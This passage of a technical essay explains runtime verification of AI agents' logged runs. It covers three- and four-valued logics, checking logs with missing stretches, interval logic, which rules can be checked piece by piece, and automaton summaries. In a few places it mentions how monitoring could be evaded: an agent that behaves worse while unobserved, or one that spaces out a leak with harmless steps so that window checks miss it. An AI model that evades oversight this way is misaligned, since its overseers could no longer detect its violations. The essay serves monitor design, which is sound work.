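The weak and strong views each answer yes or no, and each is sometimes premature. The three-valued logic of Bauer and colleagues, called LTL₃, gives a verdict only when it is final. On a finite path *u*, a formula is

- true, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies it
- false, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies it
- inconclusive otherwise.

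These are the monitor's three verdicts from the first section, with "inconclusive" in place of "undecided". They match the truncated views on most simple rules but differ when obligations conflict. Suppose a user tells the agent to close every ticket it opens, and the system's operator forbids it to close any ticket. Once the agent opens ticket 7, every continuation breaks one of the two rules, so LTL₃ reports a violation at step 4. The weak view still passes the trajectory, since no forbidden closure has happened and the required one could still come. Eisner and colleagues acknowledge that their semantics ignores whether future obligations can be met, a tradeoff that lets systems be verified against it with less computation.

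The example also shows why a monitor can't always work out the verdict on a rule from the verdicts on its parts. At step 4, the verdict on each instruction alone is inconclusive, but the two together are already violated. Bauer and colleagues conclude that LTL₃ can't be defined operator by operator. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) avoids this problem by assigning each subformula the sets of finite beginnings that settle it, which do combine operator by operator. The paper's proofs are machine-checked.

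Some rules, such as the ticket rule, never get a final verdict. After any finite path, the agent might open a ticket and leave it open forever, or close every open ticket and never open another. A property is monitorable if, after any finite path, some continuation would lead to a final verdict, so the ticket rule is not monitorable. "Nothing is deleted" is monitorable because a deletion is always possible and would permanently violate the rule.

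A rule can be monitorable even if a monitor never reaches a final verdict on some runs. For example, a monitor for "nothing is deleted" may report "inconclusive" at every step of a clean run. The combined rule "nothing is deleted, and every opened ticket eventually closes" is also monitorable, because a deletion would settle it, but a monitor still can't reach a final verdict about the tickets alone. Each part of a compound rule is therefore worth testing separately for monitorability.

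To get something more useful than "inconclusive", Bauer and colleagues split that verdict in two. Their four-valued logic, RV-LTL, consults LTLf whenever LTL₃ is inconclusive, and reports "presumably true" or "presumably false". Here are all the readings of the ticket rule on three beginnings of the run:

| Reading | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 | Steps 1–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | pass | pass | pass |
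| Neutral (LTLf) | pass | fail | pass |
| Strong | fail | fail | fail |
| Three-valued (LTL₃) | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Four-valued (RV-LTL) | presumably true | presumably false | presumably true |

The last row tells a supervisor what they would want to know, which is that something is outstanding after step 4 and nothing is after step 6. "Presumably false" describes the run's current status. It doesn't mean that the agent is likely to fail, and nearly every well-behaved run has this status at some point.

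Both logics of Bauer and colleagues consider infinite continuations, including many that an agent could never produce. Suppose a rule requires an agent to close every ticket, each ticket takes one step to close, and the agent can take at most ten steps. If five tickets are still open after eight steps, the agent can no longer satisfy the rule, but the LTL₃ verdict is still "inconclusive". A monitor can detect the failure if the rule includes the step limit.

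### When stretches are missing

So far the record has started at step 1. A checker who reads only some segments has a path with holes, which logicians call a segmentally broken path. The two outer views also extend to holes. A lenient checker assumes that each hole contains whatever the rule needs, and a strict checker assumes the worst. The agent broke the rule if the path fails even the lenient check, and kept it if the path passes even the strict one. Otherwise, the visible steps don't settle the question.

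Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, put this into practice for streams of timed events. Their monitor represents every trace that could have occurred during a gap and carries all of them through the calculation, so its output is sound whichever one really happened. Suppose a checker has steps 1 to 3 and steps 7 and 8 of the finished run, and knows that steps 4 to 6 are missing:

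| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent logs in before it reads the confidential file | satisfied | Steps 1 and 2 are both visible |
| Nothing is sent outside after a confidential read | violated | Steps 2 and 8 are both visible, and nothing in between could undo the violation |
| Nothing is deleted | undecided | The hole may contain a deletion |
| The agent closes ticket 7 | undecided | The hole may contain the closure |
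| The run contains at most five refunds | satisfied | One is visible, and three missing steps can add at most three |

The last verdict depends on knowing how many steps are missing, which is easy to work out if the log numbers its steps. The second verdict would change if the rule allowed an exception, such as a manager's approval between the read and the report, because the missing steps might include that approval.

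A single segment is a path with a hole on each side, or on only one side if it starts or ends the run. This explains the wrong verdict on the report in the first section. The reviewer of steps 7 and 8 marked the rule about confidential reads as passed, but the rule is undecided on those steps because an earlier step may have read a confidential file. The reviewer had established only that the two steps contained no violation by themselves. The rule is also undecided on steps 1 to 6, so combining the two verdicts doesn't establish that the whole run passes.

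A checker who samples segments can sometimes prove that the agent broke a rule forbidding something, but usually can't prove that the agent followed the rule. The reverse is true for rules that require something to happen at least once.

The missing steps before a segment matter most for rules that refer to the past, such as "every refund comes after a ticket has opened". LTL's operators refer to the current and later steps, but logicians often add past-time counterparts, such as "once", meaning "at this step or some earlier one". Azzopardi, Lidell and Piterman (2024), in *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata*, show that the part of the history that matters to such a formula can be written into the formula. A checker with the rewritten formula can start in the middle without going back, although someone must already have read the beginning to rewrite the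 formula.

It is a mistake to join the visible segments and treat the result as complete. In the example, the refund in step 7 would look like the agent's next action after summarising the file. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) warns that treating an incomplete stream as the original can hide violations or produce false ones. Late entries cause similar problems when several agents write to one log. In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) developed a monitor for messages that may be delayed or lost, which also uses three truth values.

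A monitor can also estimate the events it did not observe. *Monitoring with uncertainty* (Bartocci, 2013) describes monitors that switch off from time to time to avoid slowing a program down. A statistical model of the program's usual behaviour fills in the unobserved events, and the monitor reports the probability of a violation. This is reasonable when the gaps are unrelated to the program's behaviour. But an agent that can tell when it is being monitored might behave worse during the gaps, and a model fitted to its observed behaviour would then underestimate the probability of a violation.

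### Formulas about stretches instead of points

An LTL formula is true or false at a step, but many things people want to know about a run concern a stretch of steps. "The agent refunded less than $500" is true of steps 4 to 6 and of steps 7 and 8, but false of steps 4 to 8, and asking whether it's true "at step 5" makes little sense.

David Harel, Dexter Kozen and Rohit Parikh introduced process logic, a logic of this kind, around 1980. Older logics of programs compared the state before a program runs with the state after it. In process logic, a formula is true or false of a whole path, and a program stands for the set of paths it can take. A formula can therefore express that, however a given program runs after the path so far, the combined path will have a certain property. For an agent, the formula might express "whichever way the clean-up procedure goes, the run including the clean-up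 contains at most one outside message". Comparing only the start and end states could miss a message sent in between.

Interval temporal logic, which Ben Moszkowski and others developed in the early 1980s, also evaluates formulas on stretches. Its characteristic operator is called "chop". Take an interval of states *s*₀, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>. The formula "*φ* chop *ψ*" is true of it if there is some *k* such that

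*φ* is true of *s*₀, …, *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, and *ψ* is true of *s*<sub>*k*</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*n*</sub>.

The state *s*<sub>*k*</sub> belongs to both parts. If the parts shared an action instead, such as step 5, its $200 refund would be counted twice. For an agent's log, we can take the states to be the situations before and after each step, recording for example which tickets are open and how much the agent has refunded so far. The eight steps then have nine states. Chopping at the state between steps 3 and 4 puts every action in exactly one part, and the first part ends in the same state where the second begins.

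The sequence operator in Schirmer and colleagues' temporal behaviour trees works similarly. The formula holds if a suitable cut exists, and the checker has to find one. Interval logic can also require that no such cut exists. The rule about confidential files then becomes "no cut of the run has a confidential read before it and an outside message after it". The arbitrary cut after step 6 has both, so the run breaks the rule.

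Because the logic is so expressive, deciding whether any run could satisfy a formula with many nested chops and negations can take an astronomically long time. Checking one recorded run is much easier, because a program can fill in a table of intervals, much as it does for temporal behaviour trees. Moszkowski later used chop to identify formulas that hold of an interval whenever they hold of its parts, which is the property a piecewise check needs.

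### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

The division into safety and liveness is coarse. "The agent sends a report" and "every opened ticket eventually closes" are both liveness properties, but a monitor can confirm the first during a run and can never confirm the second. Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli sorted the properties that LTL can express into six classes by the form of formula each one needs. In the table, *p* is a statement about the current step and possibly earlier steps.

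| Class | Basic form | Agent example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | always *p* | The agent never deletes anything |
| Guarantee | eventually *p* | The agent sends a report |
| Obligation | "and"/"or" combinations of the two above | If the agent ever reads a confidential file, it files an access note at some point in the run |
| Response | always eventually *p* | Every opened ticket eventually closes |
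| Persistence | eventually always *p* | From some point on, all the tests pass and keep passing |
| Reactivity | "and"/"or" combinations of response and persistence | If the mail server keeps coming back online, the agent keeps delivering mail |

The ticket rule is a response property because it means that, again and again, the agent reaches a point where no ticket is open. The classes are nested. Every safety or guarantee property is also an obligation, every obligation is both a response and a persistence property, and reactivity covers everything that LTL can express. Every class above safety contains liveness properties, but liveness is not itself one of the classes.

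The six classes are all different on infinite runs, but some of the differences disappear on a finished run. "Always eventually *p*" requires that, at every step, *p* is true then or at some later step. The last step has no later steps, so *p* must be true there, which also satisfies the requirement at every earlier step. "Eventually always *p*" requires *p* to hold from some step through the end of the run. It reduces to the same condition because that stretch can be the last step alone.

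Suppose a coding agent's tests fail, pass, fail and pass, and then the run ends. Under LTLf, this run satisfies both the formula for "the tests pass again and again" and the persistence formula, "from some point on, the tests always pass". If the pattern had continued forever, only the first would be true. A person reading the log would probably not call these tests stable, but the persistence formula accepts the run because the tests happened to pass at the final step.

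On finite runs, the classes still differ in how the verdict can change as the run grows. Suppose a monitor gives the LTLf verdict after every step. For a safety property in its basic form, the verdict can change only once, from pass to fail. For a guarantee property, it can change only once, from fail to pass. An obligation built from *m* such parts allows at most *m* changes, since each part changes at most once. In the access note example, the verdict starts as a pass, becomes a fail when the agent reads the file, and becomes a pass again when the agent files the note. Response, persistence and reactivity properties have no limit in general, so a busy support agent might switch the ticket rule between pass and fail hundreds of times.

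In *An Asymptotically Correct Finite Path Semantics for LTL*, Morgenstern, Gesell and Schneider use this hierarchy to define truth values for finite paths. They note that no definition is generally accepted, so two tools may give different verdicts on the same rule and the same log. Comparing monitors therefore requires knowing which semantics each one uses.

The collapse is worse for segments because a segment's last step depends only on where the trajectory was cut, while the last step of a finished run has some meaning. The ticket rule fails on a segment that ends after step 4 and passes on one that ends after step 6, even though the agent did the same thing in both cases.

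The best remedy is often to add a number to the rule. "Every opened ticket closes within 50 steps" is a safety property, because if a ticket is still open after 50 steps, the violation is final. A monitor can report it immediately, and a segment containing the opening and the next 50 steps is enough to check that ticket. Likewise, "the tests passed at each of the last 20 steps" rules out a single lucky pass. The number is somewhat arbitrary, and too strict a limit will penalize agents for being slow on difficult tickets.

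### One path or many

Every formula so far is about a single path, so a single log can provide evidence about it. Logicians call this linear time. In branching time, each moment has several possible futures, and formulas can be about what happens in every future or in at least one. "The agent could always have stopped" is a branching-time claim. It means that at every moment of every possible run, there was some continuation in which the agent stopped. The log of a run in which the agent didn't stop can't confirm or refute this claim.

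Even a complete collection of every log two agents could produce may not distinguish them. For example, one agent asks for approval before sending an email, reads the answer, and then either sends the email or cancels. Another decides beforehand whether to send or cancel, asks anyway, and ignores the answer. If the log records only the request and the final action, both agents produce the same two logs, "ask, send" and "ask, cancel". These logs don't show that the first agent can still do either after asking, while the second can only do what it has already decided.

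To test such a claim you have to intervene, for example by restoring the agent to its situation at step 7 and letting it continue many times. One continuation in which it stops proves that it could have stopped there, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that it couldn't. If the agent would stop 5% of the time, there is about a 36% chance that 20 independent attempts would all miss this, and about a 5% chance that 60 would. At 60 attempts per step, a 1,000-step run would take 60,000 continuations, and they would still show only what the agent might have done from steps on this one path.

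A linear claim can often replace the branching claim. If the log records which tools were available at each step, "a stop command was available at every step" is an ordinary safety property that separate reviewers can check one step at a time. It shows only that the software allowed the agent to stop, which is weaker than showing that the agent might actually have stopped. This is enough for many purposes, such as checking that a safeguard was in place.

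Other requirements compare complete runs with each other, such as "the agent treats two customers alike if only their names differ". These are called hyperproperties, and a single log can't show that an agent meets them either.

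## Which properties hold of the whole whenever they hold of every piece?

Two reviewers who split the office assistant's run after step 6 can each check their own part correctly and still miss the leaked report. A reviewer can also flag a segment of a run that broke no rule, because the step that made it acceptable is in another reviewer's segment. Many rules are safe from one of these mistakes but not the other.

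### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose each reviewer treats their segment as a complete run, which is the neutral view from the previous section, and the whole run passes when every segment passes. Write *uv* for the trajectory *u* followed by the trajectory *v*. There are two conditions on a property P:

- P is closed under concatenation if *uv* is in P whenever *u* and *v* both are. The reviewers then miss no violations, because a run whose segments all pass must itself pass.
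- P is closed under factors if every segment of a trajectory in P is also in P. ("Factor" is the word for a segment in the theory of formal languages.) The reviewers then raise no false alarms, because every segment of an acceptable run passes.

Both conditions extend from two segments to any number, since you can join segments one at a time.

If a rule is closed under concatenation, a run follows it whenever every segment passes, but a failing segment needs further checking because the whole run may still comply. If the rule is closed under factors, one failing segment proves that the run broke it, though the run may also have broken it when every segment passes.

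The result also depends on how the reviewers treat the end of a segment. Under the weak view, "ticket 7 eventually closes" passes on every segment, so checking it never causes a false alarm but also never reveals that the agent left the ticket open.

### Five rules on the example run

The table applies five rules to steps 1 to 6 and to steps 7 and 8 of the example run. The last two columns cover every possible run and every possible cut.

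| Rule | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–8 | Whole run | Never misses a violation | Never raises a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is deleted | pass | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| Nothing is sent outside after a confidential read | pass | pass | fail | no | yes |
| Refunds total at most $500 | pass | pass | fail | no | yes |
| Every refund comes after a login | pass | fail | pass | yes | no |
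| The agent sends a report at some point | fail | pass | pass | yes | no |

The agent's refunds exceed the limit only when both segments are counted together. Checking each segment against the limit never causes a false alarm, since no segment can contain more refunds than the whole run.

By contrast, the login rule can fail on a segment even when the whole run follows it. The reviewer of steps 7 and 8 finds a refund and no login, because the agent logged in at step 1. But if every segment contained a login before its first refund, the whole run would follow the rule.

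The rule about sending a report is also closed under concatenation, but this is of little use because nearly every segment of a long run would fail the rule. As in the first section, the segment verdicts have to be combined with "or" instead of "and".

The first four rules are all safety properties, but checking them in pieces works for only one. It misses violations of two and raises false alarms on the other. Being a safety property is therefore not enough to make a rule checkable in pieces. However, a rule that never raises false alarms is always a safety property. Such a rule is closed under factors, so once the agent breaks it, no later step can undo the violation, because the beginning that broke the rule is a segment of every possible continuation.

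Liveness properties are even less suited to checking piece by piece, because any liveness property that a finished run can break will cause a false alarm on some acceptable run. By definition, any beginning of a run has some continuation that satisfies the property. If the property were also closed under factors, so that every contiguous piece of a satisfying run satisfied it too, then the beginning would satisfy it whatever the agent had done, and no run could break it.

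### Rules that survive every cut

Only rules that allow or forbid individual steps meet both conditions for every possible cut. The argument doesn't rely on any published theorem. Suppose a property P meets both conditions and at least one trajectory satisfies it. Let *A* be the set of steps that each satisfy P as a one-step trajectory.

1. If a trajectory is in P, each of its steps is a one-step segment of it. P is closed under factors, so every one of those steps is in *A*.
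2. If every step of a trajectory is in *A*, each step is a one-step trajectory in P. P is closed under concatenation, so joining the steps one at a time never leaves P, and the whole trajectory is in P.

P therefore contains exactly the trajectories whose steps all lie in *A*. This includes the empty trajectory if we count an empty stretch as a segment. Conversely, any property defined this way meets both conditions.

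The class of rules about single steps is small, but it covers more than a list of forbidden tools. A step includes the arguments and the result, so "no refund exceeds $400" and "no email goes to an address outside the company" both belong to it. Whether a rule belongs can depend on what the log records. For example, "the agent refunds only open tickets" is a rule about single steps if the refund tool's result includes the ticket's status, but not if the tool returns only "OK".

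The same argument works for rules that combine with "or", with pass and fail exchanged. If a run passes exactly when at least one of its segments passes, no matter how the run is cut, then the rule must be that the run contains at least one step of a certain kind.

Some other rules become checkable if reviewers answer more than one question. One is the earlier rule that an agent that reads a confidential file must file an access note at some point in the run. Combining one verdict per segment with "and" or "or" doesn't give the right answer, because the note may be in a different segment from the read. But each reviewer can report separately whether their segment contains a confidential read and whether it contains a note. The run breaks the rule exactly when at least one reviewer finds a read and none finds a note. This works because the rule allows the two events in either order.

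Requiring the conditions to hold for every cut may also be stricter than necessary when the checker chooses the cuts. For example, the rule that every refund must happen while its ticket is open is not about single steps, but it meets both conditions if the checker cuts only where no ticket is open, because each segment then starts in the same situation as the run did. In the example run, no ticket is open after step 6, so the checker can cut there, and the reviewer of steps 7 and 8 correctly finds a refund without an open ticket. But a busy support agent may always have some ticket open, which leaves no such place to cut.

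### What overlapping segments add

Suppose the agent's next action after closing a ticket must be to notify the customer. The example run breaks this rule, because the agent closes ticket 7 in step 6 and issues a refund in step 7. Cutting the run after step 6 puts the closure at the end of the first segment and the refund at the start of the second. If the first reviewer reads "next" weakly, the first segment passes and nobody notices the violation. If they read it strongly, the first segment fails, but it would fail even if step 7 were the notification. The remedy is to start the second segment at step 6, so that the two segments share a step and the second reviewer sees both actions.

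Interval temporal logic has this overlap built in, since the two parts of a chop share a state. Moszkowski, in *A Hierarchical Analysis of Propositional Temporal Logic Based on Intervals*, proves an exact version of the remedy for finite and infinite intervals. Let *T* be a condition that looks at a state and, at most, the one after it. The following two formulas are then true of the same intervals:

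G(more → *T*) ≡ (skip ∧ *T*)*

"More" means that the interval has more than one state, and "skip" that it has exactly two. The star, called chop-star, means that the interval can be cut into pieces that each satisfy the formula in the brackets, with adjacent pieces sharing the state where they meet. So *T* holds at every state except the last exactly when it holds on every two-state piece. The formula includes "more" to exempt the last state, where *T* might fail only because nothing comes next. *A Complete Axiom System for Propositional Interval Temporal Logic with Infinite Time* (Moszkowski, 2012) restates the result and notes that LTL cannot express every formula built with chop-star. The states can be any recorded items in order. If they are the agent's steps, the result covers every rule about two adjacent steps.

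Longer overlaps make it possible to check rules about longer windows. "The agent never makes three failed calls in a row" is a rule about windows of three steps, so an overlap of two steps is enough. More generally, an overlap of *k* − 1 steps keeps any *k* consecutive steps together in at least one segment. If a rule only restricts which windows of *k* steps are acceptable, the whole run satisfies it exactly when every segment does.

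These are also the only rules that work with every possible cut of this kind, except that a rule may treat trajectories shorter than *k* steps differently. Any trajectory of more than *k* steps can be split into two parts, one with every step except the last and one with only the last *k* steps. These parts share *k* − 1 steps, so the trajectory passes exactly when both parts pass. The first part is one step shorter than the trajectory, and it can be split the same way until only windows of *k* steps are left. When *k* = 1, the segments don't overlap and the rules apply to single steps.

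Formal-language theory calls these sets strictly locally testable. Under the usual definition, the rule can also restrict the first and last *k* − 1 steps, as in "the run begins with a login". The reviewers of the first and last segments can check these restrictions if they know which segments they have.

The time limit from the previous section, "every opened ticket closes within 50 steps", fits this pattern with windows of 51 steps. If a window begins with the agent opening a ticket, it must also contain the step that closes that ticket. Segments of 100 steps that overlap by 50 are enough to check this, because every window fits inside at least one segment. Tickets that the agent opens in the last 50 steps need a separate rule, because the run ends before their windows do.

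No fixed overlap between segments is enough to enforce the rule about confidential files. Suppose the agent reads the file, takes *k* harmless steps and then sends the report. No window of *k* steps contains both the read and the report. Every window in this run also occurs in some innocent run, either one where the agent reads the file and sends nothing or one where it sends a message and never reads the file. A window rule that accepts all the innocent runs must therefore accept the leak, so an agent could hide a leak by taking enough harmless steps before sending the report.

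### Moszkowski's 2-to-1 formulas

Many more rules qualify if we can tolerate false alarms and only want to avoid missing violations. Moszkowski calls a formula *A* "2-to-1" if

(*A* chop *A*) → *A*

is true of every interval. In words, if you can cut an interval into two parts that share a state and both satisfy *A*, the whole interval satisfies *A*. This is closure under concatenation for parts that share a state. If the states are the situations before and after each step, as in the previous section, every action still falls in only one part.

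Some ways of combining formulas preserve the 2-to-1 property, which avoids having to prove it separately for every rule. "And" preserves it, because if both parts of an interval satisfy *A* and *B*, the whole satisfies each of them. Moszkowski also proved that "always" preserves it, meaning that if *A* is 2-to-1, so is G *A*. Suppose G *A* is true of both parts of an interval, so *A* is true of every suffix of each part (a suffix is what remains after dropping some or none of the beginning). Any suffix of the whole interval that starts in the second part is a suffix of that part, so *A* is true of it. Any other suffix consists of a suffix of the first part followed by the entire second part. *A* is true of both, and since *A* is 2-to-1, it is true of the two combined.

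- If it begins in the second part, it is a suffix of that part, so *A* is true of it.
- If it begins in the first part, it consists of a suffix of the first part followed by the entire second part. *A* is true of both, and *A* is 2-to-1, so *A* is true of the two together.

The mathematics is simple, but according to Newcastle University's *Staff Profile* of Moszkowski, nobody had apparently noticed these properties before.

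One example is the rule that every opened ticket eventually closes. Let *A* be "if this stretch begins by opening a ticket, the ticket closes somewhere in the stretch". *A* is 2-to-1, since a closure in the first part is also a closure in the whole. The ticket rule is G *A*, so it is 2-to-1 as well. Reviewers who find that every ticket closes in the segment where it opens can conclude that the rule holds for the whole run, but they will get a false alarm for each ticket that opens in one segment and closes in a later one.

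Joining two 2-to-1 properties with "or" doesn't always give a 2-to-1 property. "The agent reads no confidential file" and "the agent sends nothing outside" are both 2-to-1, but "the agent reads no confidential file or sends nothing outside" isn't. If the agent only reads a confidential file in one part and only sends something outside in the other, each part passes, but the agent does both over the whole run. Negating a 2-to-1 property doesn't always give a 2-to-1 property either. "The agent both reads a confidential file and sends something outside" is 2-to-1, but its negation is equivalent to the "or" property above.

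Reversing time gives further results. Reversing an interval swaps the two parts of a chop, but the definition of 2-to-1 requires both parts to satisfy the same formula, so the reverse of a 2-to-1 formula is also 2-to-1. "Always" refers to every suffix, and reversal turns suffixes into prefixes. So if *A* is 2-to-1, "*A* is true of every prefix" is also 2-to-1, without a second proof. *Reversibility of Executable Interval Temporal Logic Specifications* (Cau, Kuhn and Hoey, 2021) extends the reversal operator to a version of the logic with numerical variables and uses it to return a program to its last good state.

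The prefix version is useful for rules about running totals. Let *A* be "this stretch contains at least as many approvals as refunds". Both counts add up when two stretches are joined, so *A* is 2-to-1. The rule "at every point, the agent has received at least as many approvals as it has issued refunds" is therefore also 2-to-1, by the result about prefixes. Reviewers can check this rule segment by segment without missing a violation, however many segments there are. They will get false alarms if a manager grants ten approvals at the start and the agent uses them in later segments, because those segments contain more refunds than approvals.

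Moszkowski used 2-to-1 formulas and time reversal to analyse Peterson's algorithm, a classic way to stop two programs from using the same resource at once. He describes the study as mainly an experimental proof of concept.

### Formulas that an operator leaves unchanged

In related work since the 1990s, Moszkowski has also reasoned with formulas that stay the same when a particular operator is applied to them, which he calls fixpoints. If *A* means the same as "*A* is true of every subinterval", for example, then an interval that satisfies *A* can't contain a segment that violates it. Cau and colleagues define operators for every prefix and every subinterval in terms of chop, alongside the usual "always". For finite intervals, they work out as follows:

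| *A* means the same as | What this gives a checker |
|---|---|
| *A* is true of every prefix | Once the agent violates *A*, no continuation can repair it |
| *A* is true of every suffix | If the run passes, it still passes after losing its beginning |
| *A* is true of every subinterval | No false alarms |
| *A*\*, the chop-star of *A* | No missed violations, and a single state always passes |

The condition in the last row is slightly stricter than being 2-to-1, because chop-star accepts any interval with only one state. "The agent sends a report" is 2-to-1, but it is false of a one-state interval, where the agent has not yet done anything. A 2-to-1 formula that is also true of every one-state interval belongs in the last row, since you can join any number of parts two at a time.

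When segments share a state, a formula in both of the last two rows produces no missed violations or false alarms. The same splitting argument as for windows of two steps shows that the formula passes on an interval of two or more states exactly when it passes on every pair of adjacent states in that interval.

### Testing a rule before the run

You can check whether a rule meets these conditions before the agent runs, because the answer depends only on the rule. For formulas of interval logic, this means proving that an implication is true of every interval. Moszkowski's axioms can prove every true implication of this kind in the propositional logic, but he notes that his completeness proof doesn't guarantee simple deductions.

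The test is much easier if the monitor is already a deterministic automaton. Imagine two copies of it reading the same segment. One starts fresh, like a reviewer who has seen nothing else, and the other starts in the state it would be in after some earlier steps. A program then looks for three kinds of trouble:

- The earlier steps passed and the fresh copy passes the segment, but the informed copy fails. The reviewers would miss a violation.
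- The fresh copy fails the segment, but the informed copy passes. The reviewer would raise a false alarm because the beginning of the run is missing.
- A copy that is failing can pass after further steps. The reviewer would raise a false alarm because the end of the run is missing.

If the search finds none of these, the rule meets both conditions. An automaton with *n* states has at most *n*² pairs of states to search, which a computer can do easily. The refund limit, counted in whole dollars, needs 502 states, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for any total over the limit, so there are at most 252,004 pairs to search.

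The search also produces an example of what goes wrong. The monitor for the rule about confidential files needs only three states: nothing confidential read yet, something confidential read, and rule broken. Suppose the earlier steps contain a confidential read and the segment contains an outside message. The fresh copy stays in its first state and passes the segment, while the informed copy moves to "rule broken". This is the same leak as in the example run, with the irrelevant steps removed.

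A rule that fails the test needs either extra information about the earlier steps or a stricter replacement. For example, "nothing is sent outside after a confidential read" can be replaced with "nothing is sent outside", which can be checked one step at a time. If every segment passes the stricter rule, the whole run has also followed the original. The office assistant's run would rightly fail the stricter rule at step 8, but a run in which the agent emailed a customer a receipt without opening any confidential file would also fail, even though it follows the original rule.

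## What must the check of one piece pass on to the next?

The reviewer of steps 7 and 8 could have caught the leaked report by reading the first six steps, but needed to know only that the agent had already read a confidential file. Many rules that can't be checked on isolated segments become checkable if the check of each segment passes on a short summary of such facts. The rule determines what the summary must contain.

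### A segment as a function

The previous section's monitor for the rule about confidential files has three states: "clean" (nothing confidential read yet), "read" and "violated". An outside message has no effect in the "clean" state, and no step leads out of "violated".

A reviewer who starts in the middle of the run doesn't know the monitor's state at that point. But there are only three possibilities, and the reviewer can work out where each one leads. If we cut the run after steps 3 and 6, the reviewers produce these results:

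| State on entry | Exit after steps 1–3 | Exit after steps 4–6 | Exit after steps 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | read | clean | clean |
| read | read | read | violated |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

We get the verdict by starting in "clean" and following the columns from left to right. Steps 1–3 lead to "read", steps 4–6 stay there, and steps 7–8 lead to "violated". The combined verdict is correct even though each reviewer saw only their own steps.

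To state the general result, we need what Bollig does in his lecture notes, which is to extend an automaton's transition function from single steps to whole sequences. Write *f*<sub>*u*</sub>(*q*) for the state that the automaton reaches if it starts in state *q* and reads the segment *u*. For any two consecutive segments *u* and *v*,

*f*<sub>*uv*</sub>(*q*) = *f*<sub>*v*</sub>( *f*<sub>*u*</sub>(*q*) ).

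Joining two segments composes their functions, because the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the next step. The proof is by induction on the length of *v*. If *v* is empty, both sides of the equation are *f*<sub>*u*</sub>(*q*). If the equation holds for some *v*, adding one more step to *v* applies the same transition to both sides, so it still holds.

Every rule that a finite automaton recognises can therefore be checked in pieces, including every LTL formula on finished runs, even if it does not meet the closure conditions of the previous section. The table has one row per state however long the segment is, so the verdict is short, as the first section requires. This also removes the false alarm about logins. The reviewer of steps 7 and 8 reports that the refund is a violation if nobody has logged in yet and fine otherwise, and the first segment's exit state shows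 that the agent had logged in.

A three-row table could be filled in 27 ways, but only five of them can occur for the rule about confidential files. A human reviewer could skip the automaton and pick the description that fits the segment:

- It contains no confidential read and no outside message.
- It contains a confidential read but no outside message.
- It contains an outside message but no confidential read.
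- It contains both, and every outside message comes before the first read.
- It contains an outside message after a confidential read, or in the same step.

### Handing over one state or a whole table

Reviewers who work one after another don't need tables. The first starts in "clean" and tells the second that the exit state is "read", and each later reviewer passes on an exit state in the same way. They process each step once and hand over a single word, but the last reviewer has to wait for all the others.

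Reviewers who work in parallel don't wait for the previous segment's result, but each has to make a table of the exit state for every possible entry state. With *n* states, this can take *n* times as much work. The tables can then be combined in any grouping, as long as the segments stay in order, because function composition is associative. Combining neighbours in pairs reduces 1,000 tables to one in ten rounds.

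*Simultaneous Finite Automata* (2014) notes that this idea has been known for a long time and that its weakness is the factor of *n*. Mytkowicz, Musuvathi and Schulte (2014), in *Data-Parallel Finite-State Machines*, found that the extra work is usually much smaller in practice. Their algorithm has three phases:

1. Each processor computes the table for its own part of the input.
2. One processor follows the tables from the beginning to find the true entry state of each part.
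3. Each processor runs through its part again from that state, if the user needs an output at every position and not just a final verdict.

In a check of an agent's run, the third phase would locate the violation. Only the segment that starts in a state other than "violated" and ends in "violated" needs a second reading. In the example, that segment is steps 7 and 8.

The program saves work when entry states converge. If two entry states lead to the same state partway through a segment, they stay together from then on, and the program can follow them as one. For example, "read" and "violated" merge at the first outside message. Mytkowicz and colleagues tested this on 2,711 search patterns from Snort, a program that looks for attacks in network traffic. The automata had a median of 25 states and a maximum of 4,020. Even on the worst possible inputs, around 90% of them were down to 16 or fewer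 distinct states after ten characters. On ordinary text, more than half never converged to a single state, so some extra work remained. Across three applications, the method ran up to 3 times as fast on one processor core as an optimised sequential program, and up to 21 times as fast on eight cores.

A checker can also save work by using the last few steps before a segment to rule out some of its possible entry states. For example, if the step before a segment is a confidential read, the entry state can't be "clean". *A Speculative Parallel DFA Membership Test for Multicore, SIMD and Cloud Computing* (2012) does the same with the characters just before a chunk of input.

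For a single agent run, the automaton rarely accounts for much of the checking time. A program can run a three-state monitor over a thousand labelled steps almost instantly, but producing the labels takes longer if a language model has to decide, say, whether a file counts as confidential. When each label depends on only one step, many copies of the model can label steps at the same time, and one program can then run the automaton from start to finish. Tables are more useful when the log is too big for one machine or when a reviewer has to judge a segment as a whole.

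### Trace checking on a thousand machines

Basin, Caronni and colleagues (2014), in *Scalable Offline Monitoring*, checked a log of about 26 billion events against six policies. The log covered two years of activity on more than 35,000 computers with access to sensitive resources at Google. One policy limited remote login sessions to 24 hours. Another required a computer to have been updated within the three days before anyone used it to obtain an access token.

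Basin and colleagues assigned each computer to one of 10,000 slices and split the log accordingly. Each policy concerned one computer at a time, so no slice needed a summary from another. They proved that slices of this kind are sound and complete, meaning that the monitors together report every real violation and nothing else.

With 1,000 machines, five of the policies took between 2 hours 4 minutes and 2 hours 32 minutes each to check. The monitoring time added up to about 21 days per policy, so the parallel check was roughly 200 to 250 times as fast as one machine. The policy on login sessions took almost 12 hours, a speed-up of only about 46 times, because the job couldn't finish before its slowest slice, which took 10 hours 40 minutes. An agent's log could have the same problem if one ticket or file accounts for most of the steps.

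*A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains* (2018) notes that the method works only after the fact and that an expert has to choose by hand how to split the log.

### The least that a summary can contain

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, proved in 1957, gives the minimum information that the check of one piece must pass to the next, which is just enough to tell distinguishable histories apart. Two histories are distinguishable if some continuation makes one acceptable and the other not. Suppose a rule forbids sending outside messages after reading a confidential file. "Log in" and "log in, then read a confidential file" are both acceptable so far, but they are distinguishable because sending an outside message next would break the rule only in the second.

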